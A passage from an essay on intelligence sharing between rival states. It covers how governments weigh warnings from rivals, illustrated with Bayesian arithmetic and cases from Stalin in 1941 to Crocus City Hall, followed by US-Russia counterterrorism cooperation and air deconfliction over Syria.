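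Historians may learn more from Russian files. *The Interaction of Soviet and British Special Services in the European Theatre* (Brilev, 2026) is a 688-page study of cooperation between SOE and Soviet foreign intelligence. Brilev starts from the hypothesis, which he attributes to the agencies themselves, that such cooperation was desirable and feasible, so he may be inclined to think well of it.

Most of the channels closed before the war ended. The codebreakers' contacts had faded by 1944, when London decided against inviting Soviet cipher experts to Britain. The Pickaxe flights ended in September 1944 and the work at Polyarnoe in December. The main exchange between the OSS and the NKVD lasted until March 1945, though according to an article in the CIA's files, the last message came three weeks before Truman abolished the OSS in September 1945. Each side seems to have lost interest once it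 no longer needed the other's help, which happened well before Germany surrendered. By March 1946 Britain and the United States had signed the UKUSA agreement, whose main target was the Soviet Union.

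## Why governments discount warnings from rivals

Stalin dismissed British and American warnings of a German attack in the months before Germany invaded the Soviet Union, but he accepted British intelligence after the invasion.

A government that receives a warning often has no time to check it, so it has to judge the sender instead. Some distrust of a rival is reasonable, and simple arithmetic shows how much difference that distrust makes.

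### How much a warning should change a government's mind

Bayes' rule is a formula for how far new evidence should change a belief. Suppose a government thinks there is a 1% chance that terrorists will attack its capital this month. If an attack is coming, a foreign service has a 50% chance of finding out and sending a warning. If no attack is coming, the service still sends a warning 0.5% of the time. Once a warning arrives, the chance of an attack is

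(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005) ≈ 0.50.

The same sum is easier to picture over 10,000 such months, 100 of which end in an attack. All these numbers are illustrative.

| How often the sender warns when no attack is coming | Correct warnings | False alarms | Chance that a given warning is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | about 50 | about 50% |
| 5% | 50 | 495 | about 9% |
| 50% | 50 | 4,950 | 1% |

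The sender in the last row warns just as often whether or not an attack is coming, so its warnings give the government no reason to change its beliefs about the risk of attack.

An ally's false alarms are mostly honest mistakes, but a rival may also send one deliberately to spread fear, start a quarrel with a third country or see how the police respond. Even occasional lies make a rival's warnings much less credible. Suppose half of an ally's warnings are correct. If a rival has the same record, except that it also sends a deliberately false warning in 4.5% of the months with no real threat, only 9% of its warnings will be correct.

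A second warning can raise the probability of an attack from 9% to about 50% if it comes independently from another sender with the same 5% rate of false alarms. It adds nothing if that sender is only repeating the first warning.

A government can also act on a warning it thinks is probably false. A precaution that would prevent the attack is worth taking when the chance of an attack is greater than the cost of the precaution divided by the damage the attack would do. At 9%, the damage must be at least 11 times the cost. Closing a museum for a day easily meets this condition, but mobilizing an army may not, because it could start the war it is meant to prevent.

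### Stalin and the warnings of 1941

On 1 March 1941 Sumner Welles, the US under secretary of state, told the Soviet ambassador in Washington that Germany planned to attack the Soviet Union. An American diplomat in Berlin had learned of the plans from a German opponent of Hitler.

Churchill wrote to Stalin on 3 April. He said "a trusted agent" had reported that the Germans had begun to move three armoured divisions from Romania to southern Poland, and had stopped when a coup in Yugoslavia upset their plans. The agent was invented to hide the real source, which was decrypted German messages. Churchill left Stalin to work out what the movement meant. The British ambassador, Stafford Cripps, thought the message too fragmentary to be useful and did not deliver it until 19 April.

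Cripps had given the Soviet foreign ministry a memorandum of his own the day before. It suggested that if the war dragged on, some people in Britain might be tempted to make peace and leave Germany free to expand eastward. Cripps probably hoped to frighten Stalin into cooperating, but he gave Stalin another reason to suspect Britain. On 10 May Hitler's deputy, Rudolf Hess, flew to Scotland hoping to negotiate peace, and Stalin suspected that the British were considering a deal.

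Britain had almost no major ally in Europe and would gain enormously if Germany and the Soviet Union went to war. It therefore had a motive to warn Stalin whether or not an attack was coming, which puts this case close to the last row of the table. If Stalin had responded by mobilizing, he might have provoked Hitler into attacking. Based on the British warnings alone, Stalin could quite reasonably suspect a trap.

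It was much less reasonable given everything else Stalin knew. His own agents in Berlin and Tokyo reported preparations for an attack, and German aircraft were photographing Soviet territory. But he explained much of this in the same way, and reports don't corroborate each other if the same deceiver is behind them all. In March the head of Soviet military intelligence, Filipp Golikov, told him that reports of a war that spring were probably disinformation from the British or even the Germans. In June, on a report from an agent in the German air ministry, Stalin wrote that this was "not a source but a disinformer".

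Stalin also believed that Hitler would not fight on two fronts and would make demands before he attacked. Germany encouraged these beliefs by spreading the story that its troops in the east were preparing to invade Britain. Some warnings had predicted an attack in mid-May, when Hitler had originally ordered his forces to be ready. He then postponed the attack, so accurate reports looked like false alarms.

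British intelligence had made a similar mistake. Until late spring it thought Germany was more likely to threaten the Soviet Union than to invade, and its Joint Intelligence Committee concluded only on 12 June that Hitler had decided to attack. Britain could hardly have given Stalin a firm warning in April, even if he had been willing to listen. On 14 June, eight days before the Germans invaded, Soviet newspapers printed an official statement that dismissed rumours of war and linked them to Cripps.

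### Russia's letter about Tamerlan Tsarnaev

On 15 April 2013 two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured more than 200. Tamerlan Tsarnaev, an ethnic Chechen living in the Boston area, had planted them with his younger brother. Two years earlier the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, had written to the FBI about him.

The fullest public account is a summary by the Inspectors General (2014) of the CIA, the intelligence community and the departments of Justice and Homeland Security. The FBI's office in Moscow received a memorandum from the FSB in March 2011. The FSB alleged that Tsarnaev and his mother followed radical Islam and that he was preparing to join underground groups in Dagestan and Chechnya. It gave their phone numbers and email addresses, and asked the FBI for information about them, including any plans he had to travel to Russia.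 The FSB did not warn of an attack in the United States.

The FBI opened an assessment, the lowest of its three levels of investigation. An agent searched databases, drove past Tsarnaev's home, visited his former college and interviewed him and his parents. The agent did not speak to Tsarnaev's wife or former girlfriend, visit his mosque, or ask about his plans to go to Russia. The FBI closed the assessment in June after finding no link to terrorism.

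The agent's supervisor thought what the Russians had sent "wasn't enough". The FBI asked the FSB for more in August and again in October, but the inspectors general found no sign that the FSB answered either letter before the bombing. In September the FSB gave the CIA practically the same information it had given the FBI. That information put Tsarnaev on the American terrorist watchlist, but with the wrong dates of birth from the Russian memorandum and a spelling of his name that did not match the FBI's record.

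On 21 January 2012 Tsarnaev flew to Moscow, as the FSB had said he would. This should have made the FSB's other claims more believable. The customs service's computers flagged him, but officers at the airport in New York did not inspect him because other passengers seemed more worrying. A customs officer probably told the FBI agent about the trip.

The agent later said that knowing about the trip would not have changed what he did. A senior FBI official in Boston thought that a reminder would have "changed everything". The inspectors general partly agreed with her, saying that the trip warranted further investigation, but they thought it impossible to know what would have happened.

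Russia had also recorded phone calls involving one of the brothers but did not share the details until after the attack. According to WBUR (2014), it is not clear that the FBI could have stopped Tsarnaev even with them.

The FBI had some reason to be wary, since Russia often accuses its opponents of extremism. But nothing in the inspectors general's summary suggests that the FBI ignored the letter because it came from Russia. The letter was about a danger to Russia and gave little evidence, and the FSB did not help when the FBI asked for more. The same letter from Britain might not have led to a much longer investigation, although Britain would probably have answered the FBI's questions.

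### The American duty to warn

American intelligence agencies have followed some form of a duty to warn for decades. Techdirt's *James Clapper Says Intelligence Community Has 'Duty To Warn' Endangered People* (2015) retells a former officer's story about a heavily armed CIA team in northern Iraq that visited an American missionary in 1995 to tell him that Iran's Revolutionary Guards planned to kill him. In the officer's account, the team claimed to be from the State Department, and the missionary asked whether they had anything more specific.

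The practice became a written rule in July 2015, when James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, issued Intelligence Community Directive 191. An agency that has "credible and specific information" about an impending threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone must warn either the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting them, which can be a foreign government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015) points out that the rule also covers threats to places, such as a business or a building.

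An agency can waive the duty in six situations:

- The victim, or whoever protects them, already knows about the specific threat.
- The victim is in danger only because they are taking part in an insurgency or other armed conflict.
- The agency has reasonable grounds to believe that the victim is a terrorist or a direct supporter of terrorists, an assassin, a drug trafficker or a violent criminal.
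- A warning would unduly endanger American personnel, sources, methods or operations.
- The intelligence came from a foreign partner, and a warning would unduly endanger that partner's personnel, sources, methods or operations.
- There is no reasonable way to deliver a warning.

Agencies can deliver a warning anonymously to protect a source. They must also keep records of what they told the victim and how, as the appeals court noted in *Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University v. CIA* (2021).

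The duty to warn can make a warning more believable because it partly explains why a rival is sending it. If American officials chose when to warn Russia, the FSB would have to ask each time what they hoped to gain. If they must warn whenever they have credible and specific information, a warning shows less about their motives and more about the threat. In the Bayesian model, the rule reduces the share of false alarms that are lies. A history of correct warnings has the same effect, and a standing rule helps to create that history.

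A government could still invent a threat and claim that the duty required it to pass on the warning. The exception for sources and methods also leaves officials a lot of discretion, and Techdirt thought that the directive's main purpose was to list the occasions when agencies could stay silent. Outsiders can't easily tell how often agencies do so. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, two press freedom groups asked for records showing whether American agencies had known of a threat and warned him. The courts allowed the agencies to refuse even to say whether such records existed.

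A duty to warn may also produce too many warnings, because officials who stay silent before an attack have to explain why, but they face little consequence for an unnecessary warning. The requirement for specific information limits this risk.

### The warning to Iran before Kerman

On 3 January 2024 two suicide bombers killed about 95 people in the Iranian city of Kerman, in a crowd marking four years since an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. The Islamic State, whose followers regard Shia Muslims as apostates, claimed responsibility.

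Later that month, US officials said they had privately warned Iran of a terrorist threat inside its borders. According to CBS News, the United States gave the warning a week before the bombings and had intelligence that Iran could have acted on. The two countries have no diplomatic relations, and the official quoted by The Independent did not explain how the message reached Tehran. At the time, American officials were blaming Iran for attacks on US personnel by militias allied with it, as Bertrand points out in *US secretly warned Iran before ISIS terror attack*.

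Iran denied that it had received such a warning, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, January 26, 2024* (2024). The denial is weak evidence, because a government that had ignored a warning before 95 people died would probably deny receiving it too. The headline of Iran International's *Iran Ignored US Warnings Of Impending ISIS Attack* (2024) goes further than the evidence, because Iran may have disbelieved the warning, or believed it and failed to find the bombers. If the message mentioned the ceremony for the anniversary of Soleimani's death, Iranian officials might also have wondered whether the United States, which had killed him, simply wanted to disrupt it.

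### Crocus City Hall

Much more is known about the warning the United States gave Russia two months later. According to The Washington Post, American officials told Russia on 6 March 2024 that the Islamic State was planning an attack in Moscow. They named Crocus City Hall, a concert venue on the edge of the city, as a potential target and mentioned a plan to attack a synagogue.

The FSB announced the next day that it had prevented an Islamic State attack on a Moscow synagogue. The same day, the US Embassy publicly advised Americans to avoid large gatherings, including concerts, for 48 hours. A 15-year-old who worked in the cloakroom at Crocus later said that managers had told staff about a possible attack and that security guards had brought in dogs. So the Russians seem to have taken the warning seriously at first.

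No attack came in those 48 hours. On 19 March President Putin told FSB leaders that Western warnings were "outright blackmail" and an attempt to intimidate Russian society. Three days later gunmen stormed the hall and set it on fire. They killed 150 people, according to Meduza's *From St. Petersburg to Crocus City Hall* (2026). Specialized police units reportedly took more than an hour to arrive, and the gunmen had escaped by the time the units went in.

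Russian officials then said the warning had been too general. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, complained that it "did not allow us to fully identify" the attackers. American officials replied anonymously that they had named the hall. Both statements may be true, because a warning can name a building without identifying the attackers. *U.S. Intelligence Warning to Moscow Named Specific Target of Attack*, a *New York Times* story reposted by the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center, says the venue was right but the timing was imprecise. Neither government has published the message.

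Naryshkin's complaint does not explain why the hall had so little protection, since guards don't need to know an attacker's name. Some American officials suspected that the Russians had relaxed when nothing happened within the 48 hours. Relaxing somewhat would have been reasonable. If the FSB had thought there was a 50% chance that the plot was real, and an 80% chance that a real plot would lead to an attack within two days, then two quiet days would have lowered the chance that the plot was real to 17%. A starting estimate of 9% would have fallen to 2%.

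Even a 2% chance might justify posting a few armed police at a hall that holds thousands of people. But the time limit did more harm than the vagueness Naryshkin complained about, because it made a correct warning look wrong. The extra security may also have made the gunmen wait, though nobody has established whether it did. If so, the warning delayed the attack and lost credibility because of the delay.

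Putin gave his speech 12 days after the public alert, so it can't have caused the first lapse in security, but it made arguing for keeping the guards in place harder for an FSB officer. He told the same audience that the service's most important work was in Ukraine, which he accused of terrorism. After the attack, he tried to blame Ukraine although the Islamic State had claimed it.

The warning also exposed the United States to blame. Some people on social media treated the embassy's alert as proof that the United States had organized the attack, a claim PolitiFact rated false.

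### Warnings that worked

Russia acted successfully on at least two American tips before Crocus. In December 2017 the FSB detained seven people it said belonged to the Islamic State and planned to bomb Kazan Cathedral in St Petersburg. Two days later the Kremlin credited the CIA, and Putin phoned President Trump to thank him. Courts later gave the suspects fines and prison sentences.

Putin thanked Trump again in December 2019. The FSB said it had detained two Russians who planned an attack in St Petersburg over the New Year holidays. One received eight years in a penal colony in 2021, but Meduza found no public report of a sentence for the other.

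We have only the Russian authorities' word for how serious these plots were, but they had no obvious reason to give the CIA undeserved credit. By then the two countries had years of experience with counterterrorism working groups, which may have made it easier to pass on such tips and ask questions about them.

The Kremlin said that the 2017 tip had been enough to find the suspects. Police can quickly check such a tip by following someone or searching a flat. A tip about a concert hall is much harder to confirm, because guards who see nothing suspicious can't tell whether the attackers have given up, are waiting or never existed.

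The most recent public case shows that a government can act on a rival's warning even when relations are poor. On 31 October 2026 the US Embassy in Moscow warned of a "credible threat of a mass casualty event" that day at the Tsaritsyno museum and park. Meduza's *U.S. Embassy warns of ‘mass casualty’ threat at Moscow’s Tsaritsyno museum* (2026) reports that the FSB confirmed it had received the warning and was taking action. The site closed, officially for technical reasons, and reopened the next day.

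The FSB then detained a teenager who had posted a TikTok video. It showed him with what looked like an automatic weapon, along with photographs of Tsaritsyno and the caption "I found a place", according to Meduza's *Teenager’s TikTok video prompted U.S. warning of possible Moscow terrorist attack* (2026). The FSB thanked the Americans. Nobody has shown that he would have attacked, but Russia lost only a day's visitors by assuming that he might. If the video was the only source, the United States also risked very little by sharing the tip, and the FSB could look at the evidence for itself.

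### When friends are not believed either

Governments also ignore warnings from friends, so distrust of a rival can't explain every failure. In the winter of 2021–22 the United States and Britain told Ukraine and their European allies that Russia was preparing a full-scale invasion. France and Germany also saw the troops but doubted that Putin would use them for that. The head of the French armed forces later said that his country's intelligence services had thought conquering Ukraine would be too damaging for Russia. President Zelensky complained in January that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting the economy.

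The Europeans remembered the American errors about Iraq, though they did not suspect a trap. In 2004 a US Senate committee found that most of the major judgments in the American estimate of Iraq's weapons were overstated or unsupported. *Scary intel drops are their own kind of dirty bomb* (Croucher, 2026) explains that some were built on earlier judgments without carrying over their uncertainties. Honest errors raise a sender's rate of false alarms just as lies do. The French reasoning about costs was a fixed belief of the kind that misled Stalin, and more trust in Washington might not have changed it.

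Vagueness weakens warnings from anyone. Croucher cites a November 2026 CNN report that Iran was developing plans to attack senior American officials in Washington with a chemical weapon or a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material. CNN's sources said that Iran was preparing options and that an attack was not imminent. Croucher argues that the public will hear a single urgent threat, because disclosures rarely include how confident analysts are in their judgments. A foreign government that receives one sentence below a tear line may have the same difficulty.

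Officials sometimes miss a warning because they are overloaded, which has little to do with who sent it. The customs officers in New York did not doubt Russia's word about Tsarnaev, but they were busy with other passengers. The Belgian police who mishandled Turkey's message about Ibrahim El Bakraoui were similarly overloaded.

In Sri Lanka in April 2019, even a precise warning from a friendly country did not prevent an attack. On 4 April, Indian intelligence told Sri Lankan intelligence that a local Islamist group was planning suicide attacks on churches, and named the group's leader. On Easter Sunday, 17 days later, the group bombed three churches and three hotels, killing more than 250 people. Sri Lankan officials had circulated the warning, but not to the prime minister. The president had kept him out of security meetings since they quarrelled the previous autumn.

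## The United States and Russia: counterterrorism after 9/11 and deconfliction over Syria

The United States and Russia began sharing counterterrorism intelligence after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The American tips about St Petersburg and Crocus City Hall were what remained of that much more ambitious exchange. In 2015, when both countries were bombing Syria, their militaries set up a telephone line to keep their aircraft apart. The line carried far less information than the earlier exchange but was more resilient when relations got worse.

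### What Russia offered in 2001

The two countries' intelligence services had dealt with each other before 9/11. *Russia's Impact on US National Interests* (Beebe, 2021) describes a secret channel called Gavrilov that the CIA and the KGB opened in 1983. They used it to discuss terrorist threats and other matters while backing opposite sides in the war in Afghanistan. According to the Russian scholar Stepanova, Presidents Clinton and Putin set up a working group on Afghanistan in 2000, when the Taliban were sheltering al-Qaeda there.

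Putin telephoned President Bush two days before the attacks. He said Russian intelligence had noticed signs of an operation "long in preparation" coming out of Afghanistan, which was much too vague to act on. On 24 September he announced on television what Russia would do for the American campaign there. RFE/RL (2001) lists five offers:

- cooperation between intelligence agencies
- Russian airspace for humanitarian flights
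- an understanding with Russia's Central Asian allies about flights over their territory
- help with search and rescue
- more support for the Northern Alliance, the Afghan force fighting the Taliban.

Putin also accepted American bases in Central Asia, which O'Loughlin, Ó Tuathail and Kolossov (2004) call a break from traditional Russian thinking about the region. Beebe says nearly all of Putin's senior advisers opposed helping the Americans to this extent.

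The bases, most importantly Karshi-Khanabad in Uzbekistan and Manas in Kyrgyzstan, were probably worth more to the United States than the intelligence. Without access to Central Asia, flying cargo from Germany to Bagram in Afghanistan took two or three days instead of 13 hours, according to *The Global War on Chechnya* (Kolbe, 2021). Kolbe, a former CIA officer, writes that Russia hoped in return for recognition of its status, more deference to its interests, and intelligence for its own war against separatists and Islamists in Chechnya. In Sims's terms this was a complex barter, and it was badly specified because the two governments never agreed on how much deference Russia should get in return for the bases.

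For a while the two countries exchanged intelligence often. Delegations travelled between Moscow and Washington, and each side let the other question some of its detainees. The services shared reports and tips, which led to a few arrests, and even discussed joint operations.

The working group on Afghanistan grew into the broader U.S.-Russia Counterterrorism Working Group. Richard Armitage, the US deputy secretary of state, chaired it with Vyacheslav Trubnikov, a Russian deputy foreign minister who had previously run the foreign intelligence service. By its fifteenth session, the group was dealing with intelligence sharing, police work, shoulder-fired missiles, terrorist financing, drugs and transport security. At its 2008 session, it agreed in principle to supply Russian military equipment to the Afghan army, according to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *The United States-Russia Working Group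 on Counterterrorism Joint Press Statement*. The two countries had also held a seminar on airline security in Moscow. Such projects were useful, and officials could continue them without revealing their sources to each other.

Americans who followed the exchange disagree about how useful it was. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, called Russia "one of our best allies in terms of intelligence sharing". Kolbe says this was untrue, and that Britain, France, Israel, Jordan, Morocco, Egypt and even Libya provided far more. Beebe, who once led the CIA's analysis of Russia, thinks Russian intelligence and logistical help were valuable against al-Qaeda and the Taliban. They disagree less about the bases, which Kolbe also considers critical. He and other former CIA officers knew the exchange firsthand, but some had spent their careers working against Russia and may have been inclined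 to think little of what it provided.

### Why the exchange thinned

Russian sharing fell sharply after the Taliban lost Kabul in November 2001, according to Kolbe. Russia knew a lot about Afghanistan, where the Soviet army had fought for nine years, but American officials doubted that it knew much about al-Qaeda elsewhere. Neither country had good sources on what the other most wanted, so Russia could not find Osama bin Laden for the Americans, who could not do much for Russia in Chechnya.

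The United States and Russia also disagreed about who was a terrorist. American officials distinguished Chechen separatists who did not attack civilians from terrorists who did. The United States put three Chechen groups on its terrorist lists in 2003, but the next year it gave asylum to Ilyas Akhmadov, the separatists' foreign minister, whom Russia accused of terrorism. Russian officials asked how Americans would feel if Moscow let members of al-Qaeda live and raise money in Russia. They saw the Chechen war as a fight over whether Russia would break apart, whereas nobody in Washington, Beebe points out, feared that al-Qaeda would take territory from the United States.

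CIA officers who worked on the exchange joked that the United States wanted Russia to join its Global War on Terror, while Russia wanted the United States to join a "Global War on Chechnya". The officers came to suspect that Russian reports were meant to convince them that the Chechens were part of al-Qaeda. This suspicion made even true reports less useful, because a source that always reaches the same conclusion provides very little information.

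The services also wanted different products. The Americans handed over large amounts of finished analysis, which the Russians found nearly worthless. They wanted a name and an address so they could remove someone from the battlefield. An address is much more likely to expose a source than an assessment is, and American officials had objected for years to how Russian forces treated people in Chechnya. Sometimes the Americans had nothing to give. Code and Dagger's *Ex-Spies* cites a 2011 FBI cable about Doku Umarov, a Chechen leader on the American terrorist list. Russia had been asking about him for years, but the FBI had no file on him.

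In a *Washington Post* article that Code and Dagger summarizes, four former senior CIA officers accused Russia of using the counterterrorism meetings to learn the identities of CIA officers, then passing some of those identities to hostile countries. They gave no examples, so outsiders can't check this. But a meeting reveals who attends, and both services would have known that when they chose whom to send. According to Brookings, joint work remains difficult because both are wary of sharing too much.

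American leaders kept trying to cooperate with Russia anyway. Michael Hayden, who became director of the CIA in 2006, assigned a senior team to try again, and it failed. The officer who led the team compared such efforts to buying a pet baboon, having your face ripped off and then buying another baboon, according to The Cipher Brief's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on ISIS*. In 2017, the Trump administration told the agency to make another attempt. Marc Polymeropoulos, who oversaw CIA operations in Europe and Eurasia until 2019 and was one of the four accusers, said the United States got "absolutely nothing in return", as quoted in The Daily Beast's *CIA Kept Giving Intel to Russia, Got Nothing Back*.

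By then, formal cooperation had mostly ended. In December 2013, three months before Russia annexed Crimea, Vaino (2013) found in *Can Russia and the West Cooperate More Closely on Counterterrorism?* that officials on both sides considered the existing programmes too useful to cut off. He expected that ordinary ups and downs in the relationship would not affect them much.

The Pentagon stopped exercises, bilateral meetings, port visits and planning conferences with the Russian military, according to DVIDS, a US military news service. RFE/RL reported that a presidential commission whose work included counterterrorism came to a standstill. In April 2014 the State Department also suspended some joint police work and moved the money to Ukraine, according to Interfax's *U.S. suspends several cooperation projects with Russia, diverts funding to Ukraine* (2014). Vaino was wrong about most of the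 programmes, although Russia's annexation of Crimea was more serious than an ordinary downturn in relations. Only occasional warnings about specific plots, which needed no commission or budget, clearly survived.

### A telephone line between Qatar and Latakia

On 30 September 2015 a Russian general went to the US embassy in Baghdad, announced that Russian aircraft would start bombing in Syria within the hour, and asked the Americans to keep out of the way. The United States had been bombing the Islamic State in Syria for a year and continued to do so. The two air forces were now flying in the same airspace with no agreed way to communicate.

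American and Russian officers negotiated air safety over Syria by secure video link. They had held three rounds of talks by mid-October 2015, according to DW's *US, Russia near Syria air safety deal* (2015), and signed a memorandum on the 20th. *US, Russia sign memorandum on air safety in Syria* (Ferdinando, 2015) lists its main provisions, which required crews to fly professionally at all times and use particular radio frequencies, and provided for a communication line on the ground and a working group to discuss any problems. The full text stayed secret at the Kremlin's insistence, The Washington Times (2015) reported.

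The deconfliction line ran between the American-led air operations centre at Al Udeid in Qatar and the Russian air base at Khmeimim, near Latakia on the Syrian coast. Either side could call, and usually an officer with an interpreter told the other side roughly where and when aircraft would operate, or complained that a pilot had come too close. In early 2016 the Americans also asked the Russians not to bomb an area of northern Syria where US special forces were working. They described only a broad area. Giving the teams' positions could have made it easier for the Syrian army to find them.

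The Pentagon was careful to distinguish the memorandum from an alliance. Its spokesman, Peter Cook, said it included no intelligence sharing, no target information and no military cooperation, according to Xinhua's *US, Russia sign memorandum on safe flight operations over Syria* (2015). The United States opposed Russia's support for the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, and Russia was bombing some American-backed rebels. Russia would have learned from an American target list what American intelligence could detect, and might also have inferred from the omissions which armed groups the Americans did not want to hit.

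The agreement had no penalty for violations. When a reporter asked how the United States would respond to one, Cook said it would "raise concerns" and "take it from there", according to the Washington Examiner's *Russia, U.S. reach agreement on Syrian airspace*.

The repeated game suggests why the agreement could work without one. Neither side could gain much by lying about a flight that the other was watching on radar, and both would suffer badly if their aircraft collided or shot at each other. Suppose the rivals' payoff from cheating, T, falls from 6 to 3, and P, the payoff when neither side shares, falls from 1 to −4, while R stays at 2. The weight they must put on the future then drops from 0.8 to (3 − 2)/(3 + 4), or about 0.14, which is less than the allies in the original table needed. As before, the numbers are only illustrative.

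### Three tests

On 17 September 2016, American, British, Danish and Australian aircraft attacked Syrian soldiers near Deir ez-Zor, in eastern Syria, after mistaking them for Islamic State fighters. Russia said at least 62 of the soldiers died.

The US military's investigation found that the deconfliction line failed twice that day. Before the attack, the Americans told the Russians that they would strike nine kilometres south of the Deir ez-Zor airfield. The real targets were three to six kilometres south of it, so the Russians had less chance of noticing the mistake. After the bombing began, a Russian officer called Qatar, but his usual contact wasn't available, and he waited rather than give the message to someone else. The message took 27 minutes to get through, and in that time the aircraft carried out 15 of their 37 strikes. The Americans stopped the attack within minutes of receiving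 it.

This is the best evidence that keeping the calls vague had a drawback. Russian officers knew where the Syrian army was and would probably have objected if the Americans had shown them exact coordinates the day before. But routinely sharing coordinates would also have given Russia, and through it the Syrian government, advance notice of attacks on people it might have preferred to protect.

The second test came on 7 April 2017, when President Trump ordered a missile strike on the Shayrat air base in response to a Syrian chemical attack that had killed more than 80 people. Russian personnel were at the base, so American officers used the deconfliction line to warn them an hour or more ahead, even though the Russians could pass the warning to the Syrians and very likely did. The United States then fired 59 cruise missiles, and no Russian is known to have died.

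Russia announced that it was suspending the memorandum in protest. A month later, after the two countries' top generals had spoken, it said it was ready to apply the memorandum in full again. It announced another suspension in June, after an American fighter shot down a Syrian bomber. General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the next day that officers in Qatar and Syria were still talking. Russia evidently found it useful to threaten publicly to cut the line, but actually cutting it would have endangered Russian pilots.

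In the third test, American and Russian fighters came closest to open battle. On the night of 7 February 2018, about 500 men with tanks and artillery attacked an outpost near the town of Khasham, where American special forces were working with Kurdish and Arab allies. Many of the attackers belonged to Wagner, a Russian mercenary company with close links to the Kremlin. The Americans saw the force gathering and called the Russians before and during the fight. James Mattis, then secretary of defence, later told senators that the Russian command had assured them "it was not their people". He ordered the force destroyed. Aircraft and artillery bombarded the attackers for about three hours and killed somewhere between 100 and 300 of them, including an unknown number of Russians, while no Americans died.

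The Russian officers on the telephone may not have known about the attack, or they may have known and had orders to deny it. Either way, deconfliction protects only forces that a government is willing to acknowledge, and the officers passed up the chance to stop the killing by admitting that Russians were in the column. Their denial also let both governments treat the battle as something other than a fight between the United States and Russia, which made it much easier for them not to retaliate.

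### The plan to choose targets together

In 2016 Secretary of State John Kerry sought much closer cooperation with Russia. He wanted Russia to stop the Syrian air force from bombing rebels and civilians. In return, the United States would help Russia attack Jabhat al-Nusra, al-Qaeda's branch in Syria, whose fighters were often mixed in with other rebels.

A draft from July, *Terms of Reference for the Joint Implementation Group* (2016), sets out how this would have worked. Each country would have its own headquarters near Amman in Jordan, with a shared coordination centre, and would supply information in its own language for the other to translate. The main steps were these:

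1. Within five days, if possible, the group would draw a common map of areas with many Nusra fighters.
2. Each country would pick Nusra targets under its own procedures and propose them to the other. If both agreed that a target was sound, they would exchange its exact coordinates.
3. By the day before a strike, the country carrying it out would tell the other the approximate time, the route, the kinds of forces involved, the method of attack and the precise target.
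4. When strikes began, Syrian aircraft would stop flying over the agreed areas, except for medical evacuation, aid and rescue. Russia would give notice of these flights.
5. Afterwards the two countries would exchange assessments and look into claims that they had killed civilians.

Neither the United States nor Russia could attack Nusra without the other's agreement, except to stop an imminent threat. Each could still strike the Islamic State on its own, though the joint group was meant to help them coordinate the timing.

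The final deal, dated 9 September 2016, set a truce to start at 7 p.m. on 12 September, according to the Associated Press' *Text of Syria cease-fire deal* (2016). The joint centre would open only after at least seven continuous days of compliance and the delivery of aid to Aleppo. Either country could withdraw if it thought the terms had not been met. CNN (2016) reported that Kerry had said the steps in the July version were "not based on trust", because each party had to do specific things in a set order.

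The secretary of defence, Ash Carter, argued against the deal on a conference call with the White House, according to Fox News' *Syria cease-fire set to begin after heavy fighting in Aleppo*. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who would have had to run the American strikes, would not say that he trusted the Russians or that he would be ready to begin after a week of truce. Kerry replied that the president was ready and so the military would be too, according to the Washington Examiner's *Kerry, Carter at odds over Syria plan*.

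On 22 September Senator John McCain questioned Dunford in a hearing published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *U.S. National Security Challenges and Ongoing Military Operations* (2017). McCain thought the world would blame the United States for Russian airstrikes it had helped to plan. Dunford said sharing intelligence with the Russians would not be a good idea and would not be part of the US military's role. This appears to conflict with the July terms, under which the group was to "share intelligence and develop actionable targets". The Washington Examiner's *Top general says US won’t share intel with Russians* reported that a State Department spokesman had said nine days before the hearing that the two sides would discuss how to share it. Dunford may have thought that coordinates without the evidence behind them did not count as intelligence. But even coordinates show what a country's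 sensors and agents can find, and a map separating Nusra from other rebels would also have helped Russia find the other rebels.

The Washington Institute's *Closing Loopholes in the Proposed U.S.-Russian Agreement on Syria* called the loopholes in the July draft substantial. One clause would have let Russian aircraft, with advance American agreement, defend Syrian government troops against Nusra attacks from a protected area. During a battle, the Americans would have had little time to check whether Nusra was really the attacker.

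The truce collapsed before joint targeting could be tested. The coalition's mistaken strike near Deir ez-Zor came on the truce's fifth day, and the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called it a "blatant violation", as quoted in *U.S.-Russian Agreements on Syria Break Down as the Syrian Conflict Continues* (2017). On 19 September the Syrian army declared the truce over, and that night aircraft bombed an aid convoy near Aleppo, killing about 20 people. Dunford thought the aircraft were Russian, but Moscow denied that it or Syria was responsible.

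On 3 October the United States announced that it was giving up on the plan. It brought home the staff it had sent to Geneva and Amman (Al-Monitor, 2016), but said the flight-safety channel would stay open (Associated Press, *State Department suspends contacts with Russia over Syria*, 2016).

| | Flight-safety line | Joint centre |
|---|---|---|
| What each side would reveal | Roughly where and when some aircraft would fly | Exact targets, routes and methods of attack |
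| Agreement needed before a strike | None | Both countries, for nearly every Nusra target |
| Who else had to cooperate | Nobody | The Syrian government and the rebels |
| What happened to it | Russia announced suspensions, but calls continued | It never opened |

Hostility between Washington and Moscow only partly explains this difference. The telephone line needed only two officers who wanted to keep their own pilots safe, while the joint centre also depended on a week of restraint by Syrian forces that neither country fully controlled. The centre might therefore have failed even if the Americans and Russians had trusted each other.

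American law then made anything like the joint centre very difficult. The defence act for 2017 barred military cooperation with Russia until it stopped occupying Ukrainian territory, but talks to prevent collisions continued, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Dunford: Talks With Russia Focus on Deconfliction*.

### The spy chiefs in 2025 and 2026

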